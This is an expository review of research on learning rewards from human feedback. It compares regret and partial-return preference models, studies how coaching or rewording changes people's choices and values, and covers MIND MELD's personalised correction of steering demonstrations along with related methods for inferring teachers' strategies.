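Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had earlier adapted the learner instead. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), they looked for the preference model that best described untrained people. They taught 143 people on Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with coins, sheep, roadblocks and brick roads that cost extra. The instructions stated all rewards as sums of money. They then excluded people who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

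Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, but it left a lot unexplained. The regret model gave the choices people actually made a geometric mean probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car speeding towards a brick wall. The car loses no reward until it hits the wall, so partial return ranks it above a car that has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably rank the scraped car higher.

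Another weakness of partial return is that, when people judge by it, a learner that sees only pairs of paths of equal length cannot tell apart two reward functions that differ by a constant on every move. The constant adds the same amount to both paths, so partial return still favours the same one. But the constant can change which behaviour is best. If each move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the van would do best to drive around forever and never reach the goal.

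Regret avoids this problem because the best moves always have zero regret and all others have more. With enough choices, the paths people rank highest show which moves are best. Knox and colleagues prove this for unlimited choices that follow the regret model.

In their tests with human choices, a learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal behaviour more often when it had little data. With a lot of data, both learners reached it, but the one that assumed partial return needed 375 extra choices between pairs selected to improve its performance. The researchers collected these because, after the first round of data collection, that learner always did worse than random moves.

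There are still reasons to want people to use partial return. A learner that assumes regret is slower because it has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers. Much existing software also already assumes partial return. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which novices often cannot. Knox and colleagues suggested nudging people towards a preference model as future work.

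### Five attempts to change people's choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same delivery game for most of their experiments. Everyone first learned the points system, and a control group then made choices that the researchers did not try to influence.

The first experiment tested how easily people's choices could change when the screen displayed a score next to each path. In the main round, 39 people saw the path's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Another 25, 22 and 8 people, respectively, compared extra pairs in which one path ended early. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. This method has no practical use, because calculating the scores requires already knowing the reward function.

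The second experiment replaced the display with a lesson, with ten people in each group. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is partial return. Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus V*(end). Ranking paths by this second score gives the same order as ranking them by regret, because both paths in each pair started from the same place. After practising the calculation, people compared six pairs of paths without guidance, worked through an example, and compared six more with feedback. The researchers then told them what to ignore, and they compared another six with feedback. Finally, each person compared 50 pairs without feedback or displayed scores.

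The third experiment gave people the same lesson but then moved them to a space game with different rewards. Each move there cost 5 points, or 15 in an asteroid field, and a gold nugget was worth 3. Each group again had ten people.

The last two experiments changed only the question asked of each group of nine or ten people. In the delivery game, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question aimed at partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one aimed at regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The final experiment used a version of the game with tunnels that came out at random places. One of its questions was aimed at regret and another at change in expected return.

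The table shows how often people picked the path that the target score ranked higher.

| Experiment | Target score | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lesson | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lesson | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lesson, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
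| Lesson, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In all four experiments that tested both scores, the control group agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which supports Knox and colleagues' earlier finding. The first control group may overlap with their 2022 sample, since both had 50 people and 375 extra pairs, but the lesson and question experiments recruited people separately through another website. Because untrained people already favored regret, training them to use it could change their choices less than training them to use partial return.

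### How much the lesson changed

The lesson clearly increased agreement with partial return. The increase for regret was only 6.6 percentage points, and each person supplied about a tenth of their group's choices. If one person had agreed with regret on every pair instead of half, the group's figure would have risen by about 5 points. The significance tests treat every choice as separate evidence, so they understate how much the result depends on which ten people took part.

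The trained and control groups also answered different questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while trained people answered a question that named the score they had learned, such as which path had the highest score so far. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the question alone. A group that had the lesson and then answered the control question would show whether people keep using the score when nobody asks for it.

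The exclusions also make the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to plan ahead may have helped people understand the game and pass the comprehension test. If so, the comparison with the control group understates the lesson's benefit, because the remaining controls had understood the game without it.

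Each trained group fitted its own target preference model best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore argue that the lesson's main effect was not to teach people the points system better, because a group that only understood the points better should have fitted both models best. However, people trained on regret also fitted partial return better than the controls did, so the lesson may have improved their general understanding as well.

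### Why regret training failed in the new game

In the space game, people trained on partial return still used it, but people trained on regret agreed with regret no more often than the controls. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the regret group was tired after learning two games and a demanding way to judge paths. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the partial return group. They also rated their ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. Neither difference was significant when people stayed in the delivery game.

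An average of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so fatigue may not be the main reason. To work out the biggest possible final score, people have to find the best route from the end of each path, which is hard in a game they have only just learned, whereas adding up the score so far requires no planning. A break between the lesson and the new game would help separate the effects of fatigue and unfamiliarity, since it would reduce tiredness without giving anyone more practice.

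The result still matters in practice, because people would have to learn the method on an example with known rewards and then apply it to a task where nobody has written the rewards down. This test of transfer was harder than Aoyama and Howard's second pendulum skill, because people had to apply the rule to new rewards and a new map.

### What a different question can do

Asking people about immediate outcomes increased their agreement with the partial return model by about 10 points and took almost no extra effort. Asking about decision-making did not increase agreement with the regret model. One likely reason is that people already think about good decisions when they simply say which path they prefer.

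The researchers chose the wording by proposing questions and voting on them, without testing several versions on participants, so a better question may exist. Their results are better evidence about these particular questions than about rewording in general.

In the game with tunnels, neither new question significantly moved people towards its target. But people who were asked the question aimed at change in expected return made choices that fitted regret significantly better than the control group's did. They may have judged whether entering the tunnel was a sensible gamble, even though the question was meant to make them count how it turned out. The result could also be due to chance, since the groups were small and the researchers ran several comparisons.

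A designer should not assume that a question has its intended effect. If the designer had relied on the new question and modeled people's preferences as based on change in expected return, the learner would have treated their disapproval of a lucky gamble as evidence about the rewards. It might then have underestimated how much being next to the goal was worth.

### Better choices did not always produce a better reward

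For each group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided the choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set and calculated the best policy for that reward function. They then scored each policy with the true points, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible, and called it near-optimal if it scored above 0.9.

Showing people either score led the learner to near-optimal behaviour more often than training on the control group's choices did, except that the partial return group tied with its controls when the training set was largest. Teaching people about regret also helped a learner that assumed regret-based preferences.

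Training people on partial return greatly changed their choices but did not help. A learner that assumed partial return often failed with these choices, and with larger training sets it did better with choices from people trained on regret.

The unknown constant explains at least part of this failure. Adding a constant c to every reward adds 3c to a three-move path but only c to a path that reaches the goal in one move, so comparing such paths gives the learner evidence about the constant. The display experiment deliberately included many of these comparisons. For the lesson, the researchers generated most paths from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a path that ended early. The learner may therefore still be unable to tell whether the van should finish its trip, even if people follow partial return perfectly.

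The researchers tested this by adding 50 artificial comparisons between a path that reached the goal early and one that did not end. They labelled these according to partial return under the true rewards. The learner that assumed partial return then reached near-optimal behaviour more often with every group's choices. The learner that assumed regret performed about as well as before, which suggests that the improvement did not come simply from having more correct labels. This makes the constant a convincing explanation, though the fix relied on labels calculated from the true reward.

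It is less clear why choices from people trained on regret worked well with the learner that assumes partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when such a learner is given choices based on regret. The learner assigns each move a number so that the sums over paths explain the choices. If people judge by regret, the number that fits each move is minus its regret, so the best moves get zero and worse moves get negative numbers. A robot that maximises these numbers as rewards will avoid bad moves, as its owner wanted.

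This mistake is therefore fairly harmless if the estimates are accurate. But if the estimates for good moves are slightly above zero, the robot could get stuck in a loop like Fido's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may explain their result and leave testing it to future work.

In the delivery game, both new questions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control question when the learner assumed the matching score. For partial return, this fits the change in people's choices. But the regret question had not made people agree with regret more often, so better agreement cannot explain the improvement. With nine people in each group, the improvement may just reflect who took part. The researchers randomly divided the choices into training sets in ten different ways, but the choices still came from the same people.

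### Does training change what people want?

Training people to choose differently may also change what they want. Suppose a company trains the laundry robot's owner to judge only what has happened so far, because partial return takes less computation. After months of this, she might care less that the robot is heading for the rug with muddy wheels. Her choices would then reflect her new values, and the preference model would fit them well, so testing how well it predicts her choices would not detect the change.

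Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people use their reward function to choose, not the function itself. In the delivery van example, someone who values the goal at 50 points and a coin at 1 can pick path B under one rule and path A under the other without changing either value. If the learner is given the rule the person is using, it can try to infer the same values from either choice.

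This is a good answer in principle, but the experiments do not test it, because they could not have detected a change in people's values caused by the lesson. Participants had no reason to care about a cartoon van. They learned a points system and judged the paths by it, so the reward function that stayed the same was the one in the instructions. The researchers excluded people who showed poor understanding of the game, and did not measure what participants themselves cared about before and after the lesson.

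People's ratings of the lesson give the reply some indirect support. People trained on partial return were asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far, and their average answer was 4.2 out of 7. People trained on regret gave their own rule an average of 6.3. The partial-return group mostly followed a rule they only partly agreed with, so they had evidently kept some opinion of their own. But they gave these ratings right after a short session, and someone who labels robot behaviour every day for a year might come to see the rule as common sense.

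It may also be harder to separate people's values from how they express them outside a game. The laundry robot's owner has no list of points for mud, time and noise. If she has to invent one to judge the "score so far", the training may shape her values, when it is meant to change only how she expresses them.

### People who know they are training an AI

People sometimes change their behaviour for an AI system without being taught to. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Participants responded to offers from people or from an AI system, and some of them knew that their responses would train an AI. Across five studies, people changed their behaviour to teach the AI the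 habits they wanted it to have.

According to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants acted in ways that appeared fairer. WashU reports roughly 200 to 300 participants in each study, far more than in the lesson experiments. An earlier paper by the same team (Treiman, Ho and Kool), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people still do this when the training does not benefit them, and found that they do.

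People who know an AI is learning from their answers may not choose as they otherwise would. A player who normally accepts 2 dollars out of 10 might reject the offer in order to teach the AI that such splits are unfair. A learner built on the assumption that players only want money would misinterpret the rejection. Researchers could design the learner to account for people's intentions as teachers, or they could ask players to respond as if no AI were learning from them. The second approach would again try to fit people to the algorithm, and it might fail with people who care about what the AI learns.

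The studies also suggest that the effects can last, and Government Technology, a news outlet, reports that they can create new habits in the people who do the training. Lasting habits show that changing how people respond during training can affect more than the training data, but they don't prove that people's values have changed, since people may just be repeating what they have practised. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not check whether their participants judged other things differently afterwards.

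Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, followed this up with three experiments on whether people change their behaviour intuitively or after deliberation. This matters for training people because explaining how the learner uses their answers might change a deliberate strategy but not an intuitive reaction.

In their revised paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this research and compare preference data to survey answers, which depend partly on how the questions are asked. On this view, even asking "Which path do you prefer?" influences the answer, so researchers who skip the lesson still influence people. This is a fair argument for choosing the question deliberately, but a lesson that repeatedly corrects people's judgements influences them more strongly than a neutral question does.

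A better test of the reply would use a task people already care about, such as how a robot tidies their kitchen. Before the lesson and again some weeks later, researchers could ask people which finished kitchens they like, without mentioning scores. If those choices stayed the same and the trained group's robot tidied more to their liking, the lesson would have changed only how people expressed their preferences.

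### The cost of a lesson

Participants received $7.50 for the session with a lesson and $3.75 for the session that only changed the question, at a rate of $15 an hour. A lesson therefore adds about 15 minutes per person, which is a lot for someone making 50 choices but less of a burden for someone making thousands. Changing the question adds almost no time, and neither does telling Pac-Man teachers what silence means.

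Another drawback of training is that many people could not take part usefully. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the lesson experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment. They planned for ten people per group in that question experiment but settled for nine because they could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the comprehension test in time. This is a bigger problem for a home robot, which has to learn from its owner, than for a company, which can replace paid labellers who misunderstand the task.

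The lesson on partial return seems to carry over to new tasks, while the one on regret may need to be shorter or include practice on the new task. Training people is worth the extra effort only if the preference models disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most human feedback on language models concerns single responses, where the preference models effectively do not differ. They expect their approach to be more useful for longer sequences of decisions.

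An owner trained on partial return may learn to favor collecting coins even when the route doesn't lead to the goal. If a software update then replaces the learner with one that assumes regret, the owner will teach it that coins are worth a detour. Training people on regret looks safer, because their choices also worked well with a learner that assumed partial return, but that result comes from ten people in one game.

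## Modelling one teacher's errors, then correcting the data or coaching the person

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same lesson, but people make different mistakes. When a car drifts off course, one person turns the wheel too far, and another turns it the right amount half a second late. A robot that can measure a person's habitual error could fix her corrections before learning from them, or tell her about the error so she can change the habit. Mariah Schrum and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology have tried both with the same kind of model of each person's errors.

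### Repairing a person's corrections

The simplest way to teach a car to drive is behavioural cloning, in which a person drives and the car learns to copy them. The car is trained only on good driving, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and one small error can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. In another method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the car drives and the teacher turns a steering wheel to show what it should do instead. DAgger assumes that these corrections are right. People often get them wrong, probably in part because the car doesn't respond to the wheel, so they can't see that they have turned it too far.

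Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, kept DAgger but repaired each correction before the car learned from it. Their method needs some tasks with known answers. The teacher corrects sixteen recorded drives, the first four for practice. For each drive, a path planner finds the shortest route to the goal that avoids the obstacles, and a controller calculates the wheel position that would follow it. If a is the person's wheel position at some moment and o is the correct one, the repair is

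d = o − a

A neural network learns to predict d from the person's wheel positions shortly before and after that moment and from a personal embedding. The embedding is a short list of numbers that summarises how this person errs. The repaired correction is a plus the predicted d.

Suppose an owner habitually turns the wheel twice as far as she should. When she holds it at 180 degrees, the correct position is 90, so the network should predict −90. When someone who turns the wheel only half as far as they should holds it at 180 degrees, the correct position is 360, so the network should predict +180. The same wheel position therefore needs opposite adjustments for these two people. The later wheel positions help with slow reactions, because a slow teacher's correction for this moment comes half a second later.

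Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people, adjusting the network and the 76 embeddings together. Another part of the network is trained to reconstruct each embedding from the person's corrections and the predicted repair, which pushes the embedding to carry information about that person's errors. For a new person, the network stays fixed. The new embedding starts at the average of the earlier ones and changes until the predicted repairs fit the person's errors on the calibration drives.

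### How much the labels and the driving improved

The method's best-known figure comes from a pilot with 34 people and twelve recorded drives. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) report that the repairs improved people's labels by 63 per cent on a drive left out of training. However, the network had already learned from the same people on the other drives. In the larger study, labels improved by 55 per cent for the 76 people in the training group and by 37.6 per cent for 42 new people. The figure for new people is the best guide to what a new owner could expect, although it too comes from calibration drives.

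The 42 new people then taught a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting anything. Each used MIND MELD, ordinary DAgger and behavioural cloning, in random order. According to the project's web page, *MIND MELD*, they had twelve trials with each method, on a course with more turns and obstacles than the calibration drives.

The cars trained with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained with behavioural cloning. By the seventh trial, every MIND MELD car had reached it at least once, whereas some of the other cars never did. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted late, as expected if the repairs cause the improvement, but lateness accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in that advantage.

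People also rated MIND MELD as less work than DAgger, even though they did exactly the same thing for both. This was probably because the car learned faster with MIND MELD.

### What happens when the repair is wrong

In her dissertation, *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schrum (2023) tested two ways the model could be wrong. In one test, she shifted the supposedly correct answers away from the best ones before training. MIND MELD outperformed DAgger by less as the shift grew, but it was still ahead at 15 per cent.

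In the other test, she repaired each person's corrections with another person's embedding, chosen at random, and retrained the car. The table compares the results with those of the main study. The distances are averages over trials, measured at the point where the car reached the ball or crashed.

| Method | Average distance from the ball |
|---|---|
| MIND MELD, own embedding | 20.4 |
| MIND MELD, a stranger's embedding | 22.2 |
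| DAgger | 24.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 28.2 |

The car performed significantly worse with a stranger's embedding, and the damage tended to be greater when that embedding was further from the person's own. Schrum concludes that personalisation matters. But even with a stranger's embedding, the car kept 2.6 of the 4.4 units it had gained over DAgger, so more than half of the gain may come from correcting mistakes that most people share. The comparison is rough, because the retrained cars presumably learned from corrections that people had given while MIND MELD was working properly. Still, it suggests testing a single repair learned from the 76 people and applied to everyone. This would need no calibration from a new owner and might do nearly as well.

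Mistaking a teacher's preference for an error is harder to detect. The correct answers follow the shortest route, so an owner who steers well clear of obstacles because she is cautious looks like someone who over-corrects. The repair would then bring the car closer to the obstacles than she wants. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay acknowledge this problem, using the example of a driver who prefers the scenic route, but leave it to future work.

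### Telling the teacher about the errors

Schrum later argued against her own method. If the robot silently repairs bad corrections, the teacher gets good results, has no reason to improve, and will teach badly when using a robot that can't make the repairs. People also trust a robot less when they don't understand how it works. Finally, people adapt to unfamiliar tasks better than a trained network does, so a teacher who has learned to give good corrections should cope better with a task unlike the calibration drives.

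Her alternative, Reciprocal MIND MELD, uses the embedding to advise the person. Schrum added a part to the network that predicts from the embedding how far the person over- or under-corrects and how early or late they react. This makes people with similar faults cluster together. She then calculated the embedding of an ideal teacher, whose corrections need the least repair, and drew two lines through it, one separating over-correctors from under-correctors and the other separating early reactors from late ones. The further a person's embedding is from a line, the larger that error.

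The robot compares the person's distance with those of the 76 earlier people. Anyone in the best quarter hears that their feedback is good. People in the next quarter hear that they should turn the wheel a bit less (or more), and those in the worst quarter that they should turn it a lot less (or more). "Good" is therefore relative to the earlier group, who were mostly students in their early twenties.

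As the person improves, the robot has to update its estimate. Repeating the calibration drives would work but take time, so the Embedding Predictor Network instead estimates the new embedding from the person's latest corrections, their earlier embeddings and the advice they have already heard. It has no correct answers to work from, so it relies on clues such as how fast and how far the person turns the wheel. It learned to use these clues from data on participants in the first two coaching experiments.

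Including past advice among the network's inputs carries a risk. If most people who hear "turn it less" do so, the network could learn to predict improvement after that advice, even for someone who ignored it.

### What the coaching experiments found

In the first experiment, people did the calibration drives four times. Between rounds, one group received accurate advice about over- and under-correcting, a second received none, and a third received reversed advice, so the worst teachers were told they were doing well and the best were told to change a lot. The statistics imply that there were 27 participants.

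On average, people given accurate advice moved 0.33 closer to the ideal embedding, those given reversed advice moved 0.30 further away, and those given none hardly moved (0.01). The difference between the groups was highly significant. Bad coaching changed people's teaching about as much as good coaching, so a robot with a wrong model of its teacher could make her teach worse. She might not notice, since the reversed-advice group did not rate the robot as significantly less intelligent or likeable, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

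The second experiment added advice about timing. The third used the Embedding Predictor Network to choose the advice, and tested whether the robot learned better over time and on new tasks. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) report that advice improved people's demonstrations on both kinds of error (p < .001) and that the robot learned better on new tasks (p = .045). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect. The evidence that people can follow the advice is therefore strong, but the evidence that the robot benefits only just passes the usual .05 threshold.

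These results support coaching as a way to change how people teach, but they do not show that it works better than silently repairing the data, which a designer choosing between the two would need to know. As reported, neither result compares the two approaches, and the first experiment had no group whose corrections the robot silently repaired.

Schrum's case against silent correction therefore still rests mostly on argument. One part of it conflicts somewhat with her earlier results, in which people trusted the car that silently repaired their corrections significantly more than the one that used them as given. Accurate coaching also raised trust, by 0.56 compared with 0.05 for people who were told nothing. Over months of use, a lack of understanding might reduce people's trust in a robot, but so might repeated criticism of their steering.

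A fair test would assign new teachers to silent repair, coaching, both or neither, and give every group the same amount of time. Afterwards, everyone would teach a second robot that makes no repairs. Silent repair might well work best with the first robot and coaching with the second.

### Why some goals have to be known

MIND MELD needs correct answers because a robot may not be able to work out both what its owner wants and where she goes wrong just by watching her, even for a long time.

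The Boltzmann teacher shows why it can't. This teacher's choices depend only on reliability multiplied by reward, β × r(c), so reversing the sign of both changes nothing:

(−β) × (−r(c)) = β × r(c)

An owner with β = 5 who wants to protect the rug behaves exactly like one with β = −5 who wants to ruin it but reliably picks the worst way to do so. The second description is absurd, but the robot can't rule it out however much behaviour it observes. It has to assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. The ambiguity is less absurd for the cautious driver, whose steering wide of an obstacle could be a preference or an error.

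*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) credits Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) with the general result that a robot generally cannot infer both a person's reward function and their way of choosing from behaviour alone. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The robot must either assume how people choose or learn it from cases where their goals are already known.

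Even a little knowledge of the goal can help. Schwarzer and colleagues mention a study that estimated people's driving skill using only the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. MIND MELD's calibration drives measure a person's errors more thoroughly. The goal is fixed in advance, so the network can treat every departure from the planned route as an error. The method then depends on the person erring in the same way when the goal is unknown.

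### Choosing from a list of strategies

A designer with no known answers can instead supply a list of ways in which people might teach. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot hold a joint belief about the goal θ and the person's teaching strategy φ. After each action u, it updates both:

new belief in (θ, φ) ∝ old belief in (θ, φ) × P(u | θ, φ)

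I-SABL, the dog-training learner, did something similar for the meaning of silence. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a robot must sort screws into short and long after a person points to one short screw. The person might point to the longest screw that still counts as short, or to any short screw at random.

Suppose the screws are 1 to 10 centimetres long, and the robot must infer whether the cut-off for a short screw is 4 or 8. The true cut-off is 8, and the owner picks short screws at random. She first points to the 4-centimetre screw. A robot that assumes she always picks the longest short screw becomes certain that the cut-off is 4. A robot that considers both strategies equally likely also favours the wrong cut-off, but with a probability of 91 per cent. Next she points to the 2-centimetre screw. She would not do that if she always picked the longest short screw, so the second robot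 infers that she picks at random, and its probability for a cut-off of 4 falls to 80 per cent. When she then points to the 7-centimetre screw, it can rule out 4 and conclude that the cut-off is 8. The first robot has already ruled out 8 and cannot explain her last two choices.

Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people, and a robot with the joint belief made fewer sorting errors than one that assumed either strategy for everyone. They also tested robots that started with a prior that the strategies were equally common, when 90 per cent of people used the more informative one. A robot that averaged over the strategies without updating its belief about them did worse than one that assumed everyone used the informative strategy. Despite the wrong prior, the robot with the joint belief came to perform like one given each person's strategy from the start.

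These simulated people always used one of the two strategies on the robot's list, which favours the method. A new owner needs no calibration session, but someone has to have put her strategy on the list in advance. MIND MELD's network can learn patterns of error that nobody listed, if they appear in the calibration data.

### Learning the teacher model from known rewards

A robot might not need a list of people's biases if it has enough tasks whose rewards are known. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn these biases from data. Their first algorithm trains a neural network that imitates the steps of planning. The network learns to predict what the person would do given a known reward function, including any systematic mistakes. To interpret new behaviour, the robot then searches for the reward function that would lead the network to predict it.

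Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximate planning network lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. The method also works only in small worlds where the robot can list every state.

Schwarzer and colleagues learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward, without modelling the person. In their method, Supervised Reward Inference, one network condenses several recordings of behaviour into a summary of the task. A second network uses the summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training reduces the squared error between predicted and known rewards.

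The network can also learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task, such as pointing. Suppose an owner always points slightly to the left of the object she wants. A robot built to treat her pointing as accurate will fetch the wrong thing. If the training data pair enough of her gestures with the objects she wanted, the network can learn that the target is to the right of where she points, without any theory of why she misses.

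Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with unlimited data, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behaviour allows. It scored close to the maximum possible on Rohin Shah's benchmark. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The pick-and-place task took more data than the others because the robot needs an exceptionally accurate reward function to learn it.

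The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use. If somebody teaches the owner to point straight at things, the network will still place the target to the right of her finger. Coaching a teacher can therefore break a model that has learned her old errors.

### Teachers who change while the robot models them

MIND MELD has the same weakness. Suppose the owner who used to turn the wheel twice as far as she should has learned to turn it correctly. If she now holds it at the correct 90 degrees, the old repair halves the angle to 45 and the car under-steers. Anyone who combines silent repair with coaching therefore has to keep the embedding up to date, and the Embedding Predictor Network is meant to do this.

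Schrum and colleagues assumed a constant style for their short study, and expect styles to change over longer periods. Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's strategy is constant and that the robot's behaviour cannot affect it. The second assumption looks doubtful, since Dallas and colleagues found studies in which people adjusted their teaching to a robot even when it followed a script. Losey and O'Malley suggest giving older evidence less weight, or modelling how strategies change. Giving older evidence less weight helps the robot adapt when people change, but loses useful information about people who have not changed.

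In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what a robot can infer from someone who is still learning to get what they want. The robot sees only the person's actions and not the rewards. Their example is a recommendation system for a viewer who is still finding out which films they like.

They consider two kinds of person. The first is a no-regret learner, whose total shortfall from the best fixed choice grows more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. If f(T) is the limit on this shortfall after T choices, a robot that always predicts that the person's last choice was the best one has a shortfall of at most

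f(T) + 1

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the best choice depends on the situation, the robot copies the last choice made in each situation, and the number of situations replaces the 1. The robot can therefore do almost as well as the person.

But it can't always learn how much the person likes each option. Someone who has settled on thrillers watches nothing else, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they find documentaries slightly worse or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of inferring rewards, there is a no-regret person for whom the error never averages out, however long the robot watches. This error matters if the robot has to make trade-offs, such as when no thriller is available.

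The second kind of person is a Boltzmann chooser whose estimates of the rewards improve over time. Here the occasional worse choices are useful because their frequency indicates the difference in reward. If β = 1 and the person eventually picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time and documentaries 27 per cent, the difference is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The robot can estimate it by counting all the choices so far and applying this formula. Early mistakes affect the estimate less as choices accumulate. If the first 20 choices were split evenly because the person knew nothing yet, the estimate would be about 0.8 after 100 choices and more than 0.97 after 1,000.

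This works only if the robot knows β and the person's estimates converge on the true rewards. It is still an open question whether a robot can efficiently match such a person's choice probabilities. The theory also concerns people who are learning to act from the rewards they receive. Its guarantees would not cover an owner who is learning to teach, since she may improve for a while and then get tired or careless.

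### What calibration costs

Each new teacher has to correct sixteen recorded drives before MIND MELD can repair anything. That is reasonable for someone who will teach a robot for months, but a lot for a visitor who wants to teach it one thing. The method also needed 76 people beforehand, plus a planner that could calculate the right answers.

A robot does not need a teacher for a task if a planner can calculate the right answers, so the value of calibration depends on the teacher's errors carrying over to tasks without known answers. They did carry over from simple driving courses to a harder one. The project page describes a more ambitious use, in which an owner calibrates a household robot by teaching it to move blocks and then teaches it to clean, but Schrum and colleagues had not tested this. Someone who reacts late at a steering wheel may make quite different mistakes when guiding an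 arm with several joints. Choosing which errors to give advice about also takes expert knowledge of the task.

A new algorithm is less of a problem. The repaired corrections have the same form as ordinary ones, and Schrum and colleagues point out that other methods could learn from them, including Spencer and colleagues' method for learning from interventions. Coaching should also carry over to any robot that learns from steering corrections. The owner could apply what she learned without another calibration session, but only for as long as she remembers the advice.
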